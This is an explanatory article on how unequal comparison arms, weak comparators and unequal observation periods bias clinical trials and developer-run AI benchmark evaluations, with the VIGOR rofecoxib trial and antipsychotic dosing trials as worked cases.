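# Unequal comparison arms and selective reporting of subgroups in clinical trials and developer-run AI evaluations

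## What makes a comparison between two arms fair?

A clinical trial is an experiment that compares a treatment with another treatment, a placebo or ordinary care. An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, on a set of tasks, and usually compares it with an older model, a rival's model or humans. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. AI developers run many of the evaluations of their own models and publish them in a system card, a report that accompanies a model. In both fields, the public usually hears that A did better than B.

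A claim that one arm did better than the other can mislead even when every number behind it is correct. The researchers may have recruited or observed the two arms in different periods, chosen a weak comparator, or reported only the favorable results. They can do any of these things with or without bad faith.

### Arms, comparators and outcomes

An arm is one of the groups or conditions in a comparison, such as the patients on a new drug or a model run under one set-up. The comparator, usually called the baseline in AI papers, is what the new treatment or model is tested against. The outcome is what the researchers measure in every arm.

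*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, breaks an outcome into a domain, a specific measurement, a metric for each participant, a way of summarising the group and a time point. Depression, for example, is only a domain. A complete outcome would be the proportion of patients whose total score on a depression scale has fallen by at least half when measured eight weeks after randomisation. If any element is left open, someone can choose it after seeing the data. The primary outcome is the one that matters most, and researchers name it in advance and use it to decide how many participants they need.

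The same document describes a trial in newborn babies that compared early treatment with delayed treatment for selected babies. The primary outcome was death or continued dependence on oxygen at the mother's original due date. It occurred in 429 of 1,344 babies in the early arm (31.9%) and 514 of 1,346 in the delayed arm (38.2%), a difference of 6.3 percentage points in favour of early treatment.

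### What an observed difference consists of

The 6.3-point difference may not equal the effect of early treatment. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, model each participant's outcome as the sum of the treatment's effect on that person, if treated, and the effects of everything else that matters for the result, such as age, severity of illness or the quality of the hospital. Subtracting the untreated arm's average from the treated arm's average gives the average effect of the treatment plus the net difference between the arms in all the other causes. That net difference is generally not zero in any single trial, and nobody can tell its size from the result.

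It helps to split that second term. Some differences between the arms would come back every time the researchers ran the study in the same way, and others would fall out differently at each repeat. That gives

*observed difference = true effect + systematic differences between the arms + chance*

In a laboratory, an experimenter who knows the other causes can keep the systematic term small by holding them constant. Outside it, researchers can match each treated person with a similar untreated one. Deaton and Cartwright point out that both methods fail against causes that nobody knows about or can observe.

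Randomisation addresses that problem by using an unpredictable chance process to assign each participant to an arm, so neither the doctor's judgement nor the patient's hopes can steer the sicker people to one side. Over many imagined repeats of the allocation, every other cause of the outcome, known or unknown, averages out between the arms. The process must be unpredictable because if a clinic alternates patients or assigns them by date of birth, the person enrolling them can tell which arm comes next. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that such trials generally give biased results.

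Randomised arms can still differ by chance; one may get more of the frail patients. Senn (2011), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, lists as a myth the belief that a valid inference needs balanced arms. Randomisation leaves any imbalance to chance, and statisticians can estimate how large chance differences tend to be. But it prevents systematic differences only at allocation. They return if people then refuse their assigned arm or staff care for the two arms differently.

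Trials treat patients as they arrive over months or years; the belief that they treat all patients simultaneously is another myth on Senn's list. Each patient is randomly assigned to one of the arms open that day. Randomisation therefore protects comparisons between patients who could have been assigned to either arm. A patient who joined and finished two years before the new drug became available could not have received it, so a comparison with that patient is not randomised.

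Each of the three practices acts mainly on a different term of the equation.

Unequal periods enlarge the systematic term. Medical care changes from year to year, so arms from different periods differ in more than the treatment.

An effect is always relative to a comparator, so using a weak one changes the true effect itself. Suppose a new drug helps 60 patients in 100, the best existing drug helps 55, and a placebo helps 40. The new drug's true effect is 5 percentage points against the existing drug and 20 against placebo, and a perfectly randomised trial could recover either. The error is to read the 20 points as the new drug's advantage over the existing drug.

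Choosing a favourable subset works on chance. In a group fixed beforehand, chance is as likely to flatter the treatment as to hurt it. If someone looks through many groups and reports the best one, luck has helped to pick it, and the chance term no longer averages zero. (A subset may also have a truly larger effect, in which case the fault lies in presenting it as the whole.)

### P-values, confidence intervals and the 5% rate

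Statistics deals with the chance term. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no effect" as the observed one, if the treatment had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. For the newborn trial, a standard calculation from the counts gives a p-value below 0.001. If timing made no difference and the trial was otherwise sound, fewer than one in a thousand repeats would show a gap at least this large in either direction.

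By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. This cut-off sets the false-positive rate at about 5%, meaning that about 5% of sound trials of treatments that do nothing will produce a significant result. The share of significant results that are false can be higher. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work, and their trials detect 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't work, 45 also produce significant results. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. The 5% false-positive rate holds only if researchers analyse the data once.

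A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the same kind of test would not reject at the 5% level. For the newborn trial, it runs from 2.7 to 9.9 points in favour of early treatment. If researchers calculated such intervals in many sound studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found persistent misreadings of such statistics even among people with advanced statistical training.

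A p-value is calculated by assuming that the treatment has no effect and that every other assumption behind the analysis holds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a small p-value does not identify which assumption is wrong. The treatment may work, the researchers may have departed from the protocol, or somebody may have picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. A confidence interval has the same weakness, because it allows for chance but not for a control arm from another decade. Adding participants narrows the interval but does not reduce the systematic error.

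### The three comparisons that AI developers publish

AI developers publish comparisons of three kinds, and the roles of arm, comparator and subgroup fall differently in each.

| Comparison | Arm under test | Comparator | Counterpart of the subgroup | Can researchers randomise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model against model | The new model in a given set-up | An older or rival model | Some of the tasks, runs or benchmarks | Seldom needed; both models can take every task |
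| Model against people | The model | People who attempt the same tasks | Some of the tasks, or one kind of person, such as novices | Not who is a model and who is a person |
| People with AI against people without it | People with access to the AI system | People without access | Some of the participants or tasks | Yes |

The first kind uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators can give the same question to both models, and one model's answer does not alter the question for the other. Drug trials need two groups of people, divided by chance, because a patient cannot be both treated and untreated at the same time. Benchmark evaluators have nothing to allocate, so they instead use the laboratory method of holding the other causes equal.

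Giving both arms the same tasks is the easy part of a fair comparison, and it makes a difference in their scores more informative. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the analogy of an exam. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may have had easier questions. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better if both took the same exam. This benefit comes from comparing the two models question by question, not just by their averages, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommended.

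Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error of the score (its typical chance error) is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 164, or about 4 points. Comparing two such models multiplies this by the square root of 2, and a 5% test multiplies it by 1.96, so the gap must reach about 11 points to be significant. Pairing the answers lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the unpaired method, with intervals of around 7 points either way, so many of its reported differences are not significant by that method. Wang, who works at Meta, makes this point as much to show that the method wastes information as to show that the differences are unreal.

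According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, evaluators have largely reported scores without error bars, and a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. Error bars that are reported may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

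Keeping the other conditions equal takes more care than using the same questions. Both models need the same number of attempts, because a model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 97% of the time. Wang observes that taking the majority answer over several tries also changes the score itself, not just its noise. The models need the same tools, since a model that can run code or search the web has a different task from one that cannot. They also need the same compute, the amount of processing each may use before it answers. Scoring has to be the same too, including the rule that extracts the final answer from the text, because a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong.

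Whether an inequality of this kind counts as a systematic difference or as part of the true effect depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model is more capable, extra attempts or better tools are a systematic difference that inflates the result. If the claim is that the whole product works better, including the harness (the software around the model) that customers get, the tools are part of the true effect. When a table doesn't state which claim it supports, readers may assume the stronger one, that the model itself is more capable.

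An evaluator has much less of this control when comparing a model with people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define a human baseline as a reference point tied to prevailing human abilities or ways of working. The evaluator chooses which people to include and how much time, pay and software they get, and each choice raises or lowers the baseline.

The third kind, the uplift study, is closest to a clinical trial. Researchers give some participants access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do a task. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Randomisation determines who enters each arm, but researchers must still decide what the arm without AI can use. Some studies gave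 the control arm only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provided human experts or different software. The measured uplift depends on that choice, just as a drug's measured effect depends on whether it is compared with placebo or the best existing drug.

### Error, convenience and intent

Suppose a developer's table shows a rival model five points below what it would score with the same number of attempts as the new model. This may be an error, such as an engineer leaving a setting at its default. It may be a matter of convenience, if the team copied the rival's published score from a run with fewer attempts to save the time and money of running the test again. The team may have known that the match was imperfect without expecting it to matter. Or somebody may have run the rival both ways and reported the lower score. The table looks the same in all three cases, and the reader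 should add the same five points to the rival's score.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* observes that without random assignment the choice of patients may prejudice a comparison "whether consciously or not". Random assignment addresses both cases, so there is no need to establish anyone's motive before using it. The paper likewise treats a financial conflict of interest as a risk of influence, not as evidence of wrongdoing.

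In a review of 75 methodological studies that the document cites, industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). This is good reason to look harder at how a sponsor chose its comparator, but readers can't tell from the ratio which of the favourable trials were distorted, let alone whether anyone meant to distort them. They need evidence from outside the results for that, such as a dated plan or unpublished runs.

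## What goes wrong when arms are recruited or observed over different periods?

A time trend is a change in outcomes over calendar time that would occur without the treatment. While a trial runs, medical care may change, doctors may begin to refer milder cases, or a pandemic may end. Patients who join late may therefore do better than those who joined early, even on the same treatment. The trend does little harm if the arms recruit patients over the same period, because it affects all the arms similarly. But if one arm contains more of the early patients, the trend becomes part of the difference between the arms.

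### The size of the bias

A concurrent control is a control participant who joined while the treatment under test was also open to recruitment. A non-concurrent control joined before or after that period. Suppose a share *w* of the controls joined early, and the percentage of controls who recover has since risen by *d* points. If the later controls recover at a rate *c*, the early ones recovered at *c − d*, and pooling them gives an average of

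*(1 − w) × c + w × (c − d) = c − w × d*

All the treated patients joined in the later period, so they should be compared with *c*. The pooled figure is too low by *w × d*, which overstates the drug's benefit by the same amount.

Pooling controls from different periods can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 40% of 100 early controls recover, and later 50% of 100 controls and 50% of 100 treated patients recover. The pooled control rate is 45%, so the drug seems to help 5 patients in 100. The error is 5 points because half the controls came from the earlier period, when the recovery rate was 10 points lower. If outcomes had worsened over time instead, the same mistake would hide a real benefit.

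The usual 5% false-positive rate includes a 2.5% chance of finding a false benefit. With the numbers above, that chance is about 13% by a standard calculation. With ten times as many patients in every group, it is about 74%, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

### Why platform trials reuse old controls

A platform trial tests several treatments against one shared control arm, and treatments can enter and leave while it runs. When a drug enters in the third year, the database already holds two years of control patients. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) explains that using these older controls raises the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and means that fewer new patients have to take a placebo. One of its examples is a fatty liver disease for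 which doctors measure the response with a biopsy at the start and another after 48 weeks, so each control patient the trial can do without is spared two biopsies.

Their other example, depression, shows how a platform can create its own time trend. Patients on placebo often improve, partly because they expect to. If the platform adds promising drugs and the chance of getting placebo falls, patients may have higher expectations and report more improvement. The placebo patients from the first year would then poorly represent those from the third, even if depression and its care had stayed the same.

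Even without non-concurrent controls, a simple comparison is biased if the allocation ratio changes during a time trend, as Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*. Suppose a trial first divides 200 patients equally between drug and control, then gives the drug to 200 of the next 300. If 40% of patients recover in the first period and 50% in the second, regardless of treatment, the recovery rate is 46.7% in the drug arm and 45% in the control arm, even though every control was concurrent. Comparing the arms within each period and then averaging the results removes this bias.

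AI evaluators who recruit people in rounds need to take the same care. Changes in recruitment caused problems for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in its experiments with software developers.

### Adjusting for the period

Statisticians have tried to keep the early controls and remove the trend. In their 2022 article, Bofill Roig and colleagues analyse the smallest platform trial in which the problem arises. It starts with arm 1 and a control arm. Arm 2 joins later, which divides the trial into an early and a late period. Their main regression model builds each patient's expected outcome from three quantities:

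*expected outcome = early control outcome + effect of the treatment + late-period shift*

The shift is zero for early patients and the same for every late patient, whichever arm they are in. Arm 2 has no early patients, so the information about the shift comes from arm 1 and the controls. For numerical outcomes, fitting this model amounts to comparing arm 2 with the following estimate of the late control outcome, in which each group stands for its average:

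*(1 − r) × late controls + r × (early controls + change in arm 1)*

Adding the change in arm 1 adjusts the early controls for the difference between periods. The weight *r* depends on the sizes of the groups. If arm 1 and the control arm are equally large in each period, *r* is half the share of controls who joined early, so it can't exceed one half. If there are also as many early controls as late ones, *r* is one quarter, and the estimate has 25% less variance than one from the late controls alone. Recruiting a third more late controls would reduce the variance by the same amount.

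In the useless drug example, with the percentages treated as ordinary scores, the controls rose from 40 to 50. If arm 1 rose from 45 to 55, adding its 10-point rise to the early controls' score gives 50, so the estimate is 50 and has no bias. If arm 1 rose only from 45 to 49, the early controls' adjusted score is 44. The estimate is then three quarters of 50 plus one quarter of 44, or 48.5, and the useless drug appears to add 1.5 points. In general, the remaining bias is *r* times the gap between the two trends.

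So the method's first condition is that the time trend is equal in all arms. The shape of the trend matters much less. Bofill Roig and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased if outcomes drift steadily, or rise and then fall, even though the model assumes a single step. Controlling false positives for numerical outcomes also requires careful randomisation, so they recommend assigning patients in small batches with a fixed number for each arm (block randomisation), which makes the arms fill at the same pace.

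The other condition is that the trend is additive on the model's scale. For outcomes such as recovered or not recovered, the usual model uses odds, the number who recover divided by the number who don't. Suppose recovery improves from 70% to 75% in the control arm and from 48% to 53% in arm 1, whose treatment is harmful. Both arms gained five percentage points, but the odds improved by 29% in the control arm and only 22% in arm 1. The model therefore adjusts the early controls' results upward by too little, which makes arm 2 look better than it is. This condition is harder to judge than it sounds, because doctors who say that care "improved equally" for two groups rarely have odds in mind.

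The team simulated each scenario 100,000 times with an intended false-positive rate of 2.5%. When the trends were equal on the model's scale, the rate stayed at the intended level and the trial had more power than with concurrent controls alone. When a numerical outcome improved less in arm 1 than in the control arm, the rate could exceed 5%. (The article prints "0.05%", presumably a slip for 0.05, since 0.05% would be far below the intended rate.) When arm 1 improved more, the rate fell below 1% and the trial lost power to detect drugs that work. The results were worst for yes-or-no outcomes when the treatment in arm 1 was harmful, with more than 10% of simulated trials showing a benefit from a useless drug.

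Letting arm 1 have its own trend returns the false-positive rate to normal, but it also removes the early controls from the estimate, and with them almost all of the extra power. Early controls are informative about late ones only if the shift in outcomes between periods can be measured some other way, and in this design only arm 1 can provide that measurement. Researchers can check whether the gap between arm 1 and its controls changed from one period to the next, though a small trial will often miss a change. Bofill Roig and colleagues still think the extra power can outweigh the risk, especially in small trials, if equal trends are medically plausible.

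*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023), a review of 43 methodological articles, describes another method called "test-then-pool". Researchers test whether early and late controls differ, discard the early ones if the test finds a difference, and pool them all if it doesn't. With the numbers used above, a 5% test comparing 100 controls at 40% with 100 at 50% would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of trials, the researchers would pool the controls and keep the bias. Most of the reviewed articles instead use methods that give the older data less weight, often reducing it further as the two groups of controls diverge. This limits the bias, but some of these methods can still produce too many false positives when there is a trend.

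### Historical controls

The early controls of a platform trial at least followed the same protocol. Many older studies relied on historical controls, meaning patients from past records or an earlier trial. A typical design compared two consecutive series of patients in one hospital, one from before doctors adopted a treatment and one from after.

*Randomized Versus Historical Controls* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined six therapeutic questions studied with both randomised and historically controlled trials. According to Altman and colleagues, the historically controlled trials consistently tended to give more optimistic results than randomised trials of the same treatments. Because the treatments were the same, the difference is unlikely to come from one design having tested better drugs.

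The cause of this pattern is less certain. Improving care would produce it, because it makes *d* positive. The pattern would also appear if doctors gave the new treatment to the patients most likely to do well, or if journals published studies that looked uncontrolled only when the results were striking. We can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Altman and colleagues regard historical controls as justifiable only in tightly controlled situations with relatively rare conditions.

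*Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* reports that death rates differed significantly between treated and control patients in 8.8% of studies that concealed the random assignment from the people enrolling patients, 24.4% of those that randomised openly and 58.1% of those that did not randomise. The non-randomised group was not limited to studies with historical controls. Effective treatments will account for some of the differences in death rates. But the paper also reports that at least one characteristic that affects a patient's prospects was unevenly distributed in 14.0%, 26.7% and 58.1% of the same three groups respectively, so the arms often differed before anyone received treatment.

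### What regulators accept

For their review, Bofill Roig and colleagues also read 37 guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency and the international body that harmonises their requirements. Only four dealt specifically with platform trials. All four raised the possibility of drift over time, but three gave no further direction. The fourth, the FDA's guidance on COVID-19 trials, clearly opposed non-concurrent controls. Care for COVID-19 was changing so fast that a patient from a few months earlier could be a misleading comparator.

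Most of the 37 guidelines discussed controls from outside the trial. Thirty warned that these patients might not be comparable to those in the trial. Twelve accepted outside or older controls for rare diseases, and twelve accepted them for particular conditions. The guidelines were vague about statistical methods, usually mentioning one in passing if at all.

That was the position in May 2021, when the search for guidelines ended, and it gave sponsors little guidance. The reviewers consider a platform trial's earlier controls safer than external ones because nobody has picked them from a choice of datasets, the trial can use the same measurements throughout, and its staff know when the standard of care changed. These advantages don't make patients recruited before and after such a change comparable, but they help analysts decide which patients to exclude.

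### VIGOR and the two closing dates

Researchers can recruit two arms together and follow them for equally long, but still mislead readers if they count benefits and harms over different periods. The best-known case is VIGOR, Merck's trial of its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx).

Berman (2021), a severe critic of Merck, the FDA and the journal that published the VIGOR trial, describes the trial in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*. VIGOR randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or 500 mg of an older painkiller, naproxen, twice a day. Merck wanted to know whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach and gut, and patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious upper gastrointestinal events as those on naproxen.

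The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The paper reported heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen. Berman objects that it compared the drugs in opposite directions for stomach problems and heart attacks. It gave the risk of stomach problems with rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks with naproxen relative to rofecoxib, which was 0.2. Readers had to invert that figure to see that rofecoxib patients had several times as many heart attacks.

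The article also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib arm. The trial counted gastrointestinal events to a later date than cardiovascular ones, and these three happened between the two dates. In December 2005 the journal's editors published *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), which gives the numbers with and without them. The relative risk here is the heart-attack rate with rofecoxib divided by the rate with naproxen.

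| Patients and cases counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, three cases omitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, three cases included | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical need for aspirin, three cases omitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical need for aspirin, three cases included | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

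The remaining patients had a medical need for low-dose aspirin, which can prevent heart attacks but which VIGOR did not allow. Eight of them had heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen. According to Curfman and colleagues, omitting the three cases led to the misleading conclusion that the risk differed between patients who needed aspirin and those who did not. That conclusion mattered commercially because most patients did not need aspirin and could believe the risk did not apply to them. The corrected confidence interval for patients who did not need aspirin still just includes a relative risk of 1, so the three additional cases did not prove that rofecoxib put these patients at risk, but they did make it harder to reassure them.

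The earlier closing date for cardiovascular events, 10 February 2000, shortened observation about equally in both arms. The editors estimated that each arm had about 2,315 person-years of observation by that date and about 2,700 by the end of the trial. In the rofecoxib arm, the heart-attack rate was about 7.3 per 1,000 person-years up to the closing date and 7.8 between then and the end. The three missing cases were roughly as many as expected from the earlier rate, and leaving them out barely changed the arm's rate.

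The unequal periods distorted the comparison between rofecoxib's benefit and its harm. Someone weighing the stomach bleeds the drug prevented against the heart attacks that came with it would have counted bleeds over the whole trial but heart attacks over only part of it, and so found 13 extra heart attacks instead of 16.

### Was the date fixed in advance?

The editors complained mainly about what the authors had known. A Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which lawyers suing the company had obtained by subpoena, indicated that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. The editors also found from a diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. They wrote that the omissions and deletions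 "call into question the integrity of the data" on cardiovascular harm.

Merck replied that the heart attacks had occurred "after the pre-specified cut-off date", as the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported. According to the trade magazine MM+M, Merck also said that the heart attacks did not materially change the article's conclusions and that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000. In a later statement, Merck (2006) stood by both its analysis and its disclosure.

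Thomas Schnitzer, an author from outside the company, defended the article in an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that researchers must decide when a trial stops and not change the rules afterwards, that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same, and that the outside authors learned of the three cases only after publication. He also said that the deleted table had been empty. Schnitzer was by then leading trials for another company, NicOx, which had recently signed a deal with Merck. The journal's editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that authors must present all relevant data on risk in a drug-safety study, including unexpected harms.

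Schnitzer is right about the ratio. The two confidence intervals in the table nearly coincide, and either figure should have caused alarm. His appeal to a fixed date is weaker. A fixed date protects against cherry-picking if the people who choose it don't know how the data look on either side. Accounts of how this date was chosen differ. Schnitzer said that the trial's independent safety board set it. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, told Gregoire, a reporter for CMAJ, that the board saw a trend in cardiovascular events just weeks before the trial closed, and that Merck then made a decision in response to its recommendations. On her account, somebody could have seen the trend before the date was chosen, but we can't tell from either account whether the people who chose it had.

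An earlier cutoff date can also have an administrative purpose, since experts need time to confirm each reported heart attack. The journal nevertheless called Merck's choice an "untenable feature of trial design". Bombardier answered that journals did not normally report such dates at the time. A public trial registry entry could have shown when Merck set the date and what it had previously planned.

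Even if the date was chosen in good faith, it explains only why the three cases were absent from the main analysis. The authors could have kept to the plan and still reported the cases in a separate sentence, and those who knew about them had two revisions in which to add it.

The FDA had published the updated figures in February 2001, almost five years before the journal's expression of concern. James Wright, a drug researcher whom law firms had hired as an expert witness in the Vioxx cases, told CMAJ that the editors should have reacted when the FDA published the figures. The editors said they had believed until November 2005 that the authors had learned of the events too late to include them.

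Another painkiller trial of the same period raised a similar problem, even though it used a single closing date for both arms. The published report said that celecoxib, a rival of rofecoxib, caused fewer ulcers than older drugs after six months. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, the researchers already had the results for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage, and did not disclose them. The comparison looked fair because it covered the same six months in both arms. There can be good reasons to trust the early part of a trial more, for instance if many patients drop out later, but readers can only judge such a reason if they know that the later part exists. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists the case among several in which the published and the complete data supported different conclusions.

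### Was rofecoxib harmful or naproxen protective?

VIGOR had no placebo arm, so its heart-attack result could have arisen because rofecoxib causes heart attacks or because naproxen prevents them. The authors favoured the second explanation, arguing that naproxen stops blood platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does. Berman quotes an FDA medical reviewer, Shari Targum, who objected that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported that explanation.

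The FDA's advisers discussed the question in February 2001. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist and one of the trial's authors, told them that the cardiovascular risk with rofecoxib was similar to that with placebo and with painkillers that don't affect platelets. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, thought naproxen probably explained the result at least in part. He compared its heart-attack rates with those of aspirin users in a recently published trial, so his controls came from a different study and period. The acting chair cautioned that these figures did not have the same standing as the data before the committee.

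Clearer evidence eventually came from a placebo-controlled trial in which Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. The dose was 25 mg a day, half that used in VIGOR. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that patients on rofecoxib in that trial had about twice the heart-attack risk of those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. A recent British study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, avoided using naproxen as the comparator by comparing current users of rofecoxib with past users. Current users had 1.18 times the rate of major cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.29). This increase is much smaller, but the study counted a broader set of events, at the doses doctors prescribed, and was not randomised.

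These results rule out naproxen as the whole explanation, though it could still be part of one. If rofecoxib doubles the risk of heart attack compared with placebo and multiplies it by five compared with naproxen, then naproxen would have to cut the risk by 60%. That estimate is uncertain because the two trials used different doses and different patients, and because VIGOR's naproxen arm had only four heart attacks, which makes its data compatible with a relative risk anywhere from 1.7 to 20.

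## How far can the choice of comparator decide the result of a trial?

The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen. If naproxen protects the heart, rofecoxib would have looked less dangerous against a placebo. A trial's designers choose the comparator, its dose and the patients who will take it, and these choices help determine how well a new treatment must perform to look better.

### Comparators that are easy to beat

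A trial with a weak comparator can be flawless and still answer a different question from the one its readers have in mind.

| Comparator | Question the trial answers | Question the reader thinks it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, although an effective treatment exists | Is the new drug better than no drug? | Is it better than what doctors already prescribe? |
| A rival drug at too low a dose | Does the new drug work better than a little of the rival? | Does it work better than the rival? |
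| A rival drug at too high a dose | Is the new drug easier to tolerate than too much of the rival? | Does it have fewer side effects than the rival in normal use? |
| An outdated standard of care | Is the new drug better than what patients used to get? | Is it better than what they would get today? |
| A waiting list | Is it better to be in treatment than to wait for it? | Does this particular treatment work better than another? |

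FDA published the international guideline on choosing control groups, ICH E10, as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). According to E10, a placebo trial with no active comparator gives little useful information about which of two treatments works better. Comparing separate placebo trials of the two treatments isn't reliable either, because the conditions may have been quite different. But a placebo arm isn't always a weak comparator, because in an add-on trial every patient receives the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo.

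Even the right comparator at the right dose is at a disadvantage if many participants have already failed to respond to it. The timing of the measurements matters too. In a trial of painkillers after dental work, a fast-acting drug looks better if the first hours get more weight, and a long-lasting one if later hours do.

In a waiting-list trial, the control participants receive the treatment only after the trial ends. Researchers often use this design for talking therapies, which have no convincing placebo pill. E10 has no separate category for waiting lists, but they share the main weakness of its no-treatment control, which is that participants know which arm they are in. Those in treatment may report feeling better because they expect to, and those on the list may put off looking for help elsewhere. E10 considers a no-treatment control suitable only when blinding is difficult or impossible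 and the outcomes are objective, and answers to a mood questionnaire are not objective.

### When rival sponsors test the same drugs

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared the newer drugs for schizophrenia directly with one another. Drug companies had fully or partly funded 33 of them. The team hid the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials (90%), including 19 of the 21 whose abstracts had passed peer review.

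Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them. This can happen even when both trials report accurate results for the doses they tested. Suppose two drugs each help 55 patients in 100 at their best dose and 45 in 100 at a poor one. If each manufacturer tests its own drug at the best dose and its rival's at the poor one, each will find its own drug 10 percentage points better.

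Heres and colleagues found doses that fit this pattern. Studies from the mid-1990s pointed to 4 to 8 mg of risperidone a day, because higher doses caused more movement disorders without working any better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, whereas competitors consistently used higher doses, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials of olanzapine often stopped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In several trials clozapine patients averaged less than 400 mg, although earlier work had found 600 or 900 mg highly effective in patients whom other drugs had not helped.

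The drugs also differed in how quickly patients could reach a full dose. Doctors must raise the dose of risperidone in steps, but not that of olanzapine, so olanzapine patients may spend longer on a full dose in a short trial. Doctors had also been prescribing risperidone for more than five years when several of the newer drugs arrived, yet the reports seldom recorded whether the trials had excluded patients for whom it had already failed. In two trials, the sponsor's drug needed only a little over 60% of the comparator's effect to count as equivalent.

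Heres and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, because only repeating a trial with the suspect feature changed could show how much that feature mattered. They thought most of the features were subtle and did not see them as attempts to mislead. For instance, the earliest trials probably began before the evidence on risperidone doses was available. They also found that company trials were often better run than independent trials, and that the independent trials had between 9 and 113 patients per group.

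Independent trials can have the same problem with doses. In CATIE, a trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health, patients on olanzapine were less likely to stop their treatment than those on other drugs. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that some critics put this down to dose. Patients took an average of 20.1 mg of olanzapine, which doctors generally consider equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but those on ziprasidone averaged only 112.8 mg, about 30% less. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the rival manufacturer to propose the dose of its own drug, or naming outside experts who chose it. (AI developers face a similar choice when they pick the settings for a rival's model.)

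### Sponsorship and results across medicine

The ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions in industry-funded research, mentioned earlier, comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Industry studies also had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured the treatment, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the confidence interval for that comparison, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support any conclusion.

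Ordinary risk-of-bias scores do not explain sponsors' advantage. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies reported satisfactory blinding 1.25 times as often as other studies. We would expect this if sponsors gain part of their advantage through the comparator, because such scores mainly assess whether a trial measured its chosen comparison correctly. A well-blinded trial would pass even if it compared a good dose of one drug with a poor dose of another.

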